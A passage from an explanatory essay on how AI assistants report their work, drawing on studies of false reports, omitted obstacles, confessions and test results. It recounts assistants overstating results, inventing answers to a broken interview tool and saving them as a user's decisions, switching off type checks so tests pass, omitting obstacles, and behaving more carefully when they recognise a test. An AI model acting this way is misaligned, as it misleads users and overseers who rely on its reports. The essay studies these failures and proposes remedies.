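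Even so, a comparison with Tang and colleagues suggests that many misleading reports draw no complaint. Even if each of their roughly 3,600 episodes of false reporting had come from a different session, users would have complained about false reports in 18% of their sessions, about half of Transluce's 34.7%. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different sessions and use different definitions.

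The large gap between *SWE-chat* and Transluce's own sessions may reflect the type of work as well as the users. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that assistants often oversell their work when he uses them. He notes that he often gives them tasks that are very hard or whose results are hard to check, and lets them run unattended for a long time, which probably makes the problem more common and more visible.

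Users often don't mention errors outside programming either. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations from WildChat and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the cases where something had gone wrong. Some of those users may have noticed the failure and left without mentioning it, so the share of failures that users miss may be lower than 79%. Either way, the assistant has no objection to respond to in a correction round.

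Potts and Sudhof also replaced the original answers, from around 2024, with answers from three current models. The new answers had far fewer failures, but the great majority were still invisible. No real user saw the new answers, so this second result depends on a judgment about how people would have reacted.

### Omitted obstacles in newer models

A model can behave better yet report its problems less fully. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two other tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding assistant.

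An instruction to report obstacles contains no information about what went wrong, so where it worked, the model must already have had that information and left it out. Similarly, adding "Wait" led models to correct errors they already had the knowledge to fix.

The improvement may be smaller in everyday use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's published safety document on the models, highlights the document's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may report more carefully there than it does for an ordinary user.

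### Separate honesty reports

The usual summary at the end of a task should both inform the user and satisfy her, and these purposes can conflict. OpenAI researchers tried to separate them in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had answered, they asked it for a *confession*, a second report listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it had followed each one, and where it was unsure.

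During training, the score for the confession depended only on its honesty and had no effect on the score for the answer. A model that had cheated on a programming test could therefore admit it without lowering its score. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases where the model behaved well, so if it had misbehaved in 22% of all cases, it would have failed to confess one violation in five. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, so the model was already fairly honest when the researchers asked it directly.

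A confession doesn't make the answer more accurate unless someone acts on it, and a model can't confess to an error it hasn't noticed. The shop owner's assistant could admit that it never opened the deposit records but still list the wrong total as correct. A full confession also takes time to read, and for a short task it could be longer than the work. An assistant could instead show the user only the instructions it broke or was unsure about, and use the rest of the confession to decide what to recheck before delivering the work.

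### Lists of assumptions and unresolved failures

A short list of assumptions and unresolved failures is quicker to read because it leaves out everything that went to plan. Models often don't give this information unprompted, as the flight-reservation tests showed. The Codex result shows that instructions can make these disclosures more common, but it doesn't show that users then catch more errors. The closest evidence on that is Atlassian's experiment with an "Early Draft" label.

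Caveats have to be specific. Transluce's judge accepted a caveat only if it named the actual gap. A user can't tell from "Let me know if you hit issues" that the assistant never ran the tests. If the assistant writes "I couldn't test this page in a browser," she knows what to check.

A list of decisions can itself be false, as in one of Transluce's severe cases. An assistant was supposed to interview a user about a project and record the answers for other assistants to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned empty replies to all 16. The assistant invented an answer each time, saved the answers as the user's decisions and presented a summary of about a dozen of them. The user wrote back, confused about where the answers had come from, since nobody had asked any questions. The assistant then admitted that it had made them up. The summary gave the user a chance to discover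 the problem before other assistants relied on the saved answers.

This risk grows when assistants carry on without waiting for a reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model can ask a question in Codex while it continues with other work. If the user doesn't answer, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for her answer on consequential decisions. She may open the finished work before she sees the question, so the assistant's report should list any assumption it made in place of her answer.

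### Attached test output

Attaching a test's output lets the user see whether the test ran and what it covered. In an example of accurate reporting from Transluce's judge guidelines, an assistant said that 256 tests had passed and that it had left out eight others, which matched the output exactly. A user can read a summary like this in seconds, while a full log may run to thousands of lines, but she still has to know what the tests cover.

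The output should come straight from the program that ran the tests, because a model can invent results when it writes them out itself. It should also list any tests the assistant skipped, changed or switched off. Transluce found that assistants had weakened or bypassed a check on their work without permission in 14.7% of *SWE-chat* sessions. The cases were severe in 1.9% of sessions, although almost half of those came from one user whose projects had unusually detailed review rules. In one session, an assistant turned off data type checks by adding a line to the top of each test file. A clean result after such a change is genuine, but it means much less than the user would think.

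Even code that really passes its tests can contain errors. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this by giving coding assistants one set of tests to work with and keeping another hidden. For a database program, the visible tests try each type of command separately, while the hidden ones combine them as a real user would, so an assistant's code can pass the first set and fail the second. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that software maintainers would have rejected many changes that had passed automated tests.

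For the sales report, the equivalent of a test result is a line such as "New York $41,200 + Los Angeles $38,650 = $79,850". The owner can check the sum in a few seconds, but she can't see from it which sales went into the two figures.

### Visible changes between drafts

Marking the differences between two drafts helps the user check corrections without rereading everything. It saves less reading when the assistant has rewritten more. GPT-5.5's light edits to abstracts would have left little to check, but if an assistant rewords a whole report, nearly every line will be marked.

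Marked changes should be most useful for finding damage, such as the points that research assistants dropped when revising their reports. A reader is unlikely to notice that a paragraph has disappeared unless the new report shows it crossed out. A program should compare the two versions, since an assistant that dropped a paragraph by accident won't mention it in its own summary of changes.

The method doesn't help readers find errors that remain from the first draft. It may make them harder to find, because it draws attention to the parts that changed. If the assistant corrects the total but leaves the days in UTC, the owner will see only the correct total marked and may not check the days.

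### What to tell the shop owner

An assistant that reported every correction would make the important ones easy to miss. What a user needs to know depends on whether they have already relied on the old version, whether the assistant had to make an assumption, and whether only the user can resolve the issue.

| Repair or problem | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| It corrects the total before she sees a draft | No mention |
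| It corrects the total after she has seen the draft | One line with the old and new figures |
| It uses local time because December's report did | One line naming the time zone and the source |
| It assigns three unlabelled payments to New York | One line stating the rule |
| It did not compare the totals with the deposits | Make the comparison, or one line stating that it did not |
| The records for 29 January would not load | One line beside the total, and a question if she may have a copy |
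| It has no clue about the time zone, and her form has room for only one total | A question |
| New York's cash sales are $600 higher than its cash deposits | A question |

The assistant doesn't need to mention the first repair, because the correct total follows from two figures in the report and she never saw the wrong one. She might want to know how often the assistant makes mistakes, but a log she can open at any time would show her that. In the last case, the sales records may be right and the cash still in the till, so the assistant should leave the sales figure unchanged and ask her where the money is.

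In the earlier worked example, adding one line to the report can sometimes replace a question. Acting was worth 8.05 and asking 9 when the assistant was 70% sure that local time was right and the owner noticed half of the wrong reports. If a line naming the time zone raises her chance of noticing a wrong choice to 90%, and reading it subtracts 0.05, acting is worth 8.84, nearly as much as asking. If the assistant is 80% sure instead of 70%, acting with the line is worth 9.21, more than asking.

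With the line included, the assistant should ask if its confidence is below about 74%, instead of about 85%. The 90% is a guess, and it assumes that she reads the line. She is more likely to read it next to the totals than as the ninth item in a list at the end.
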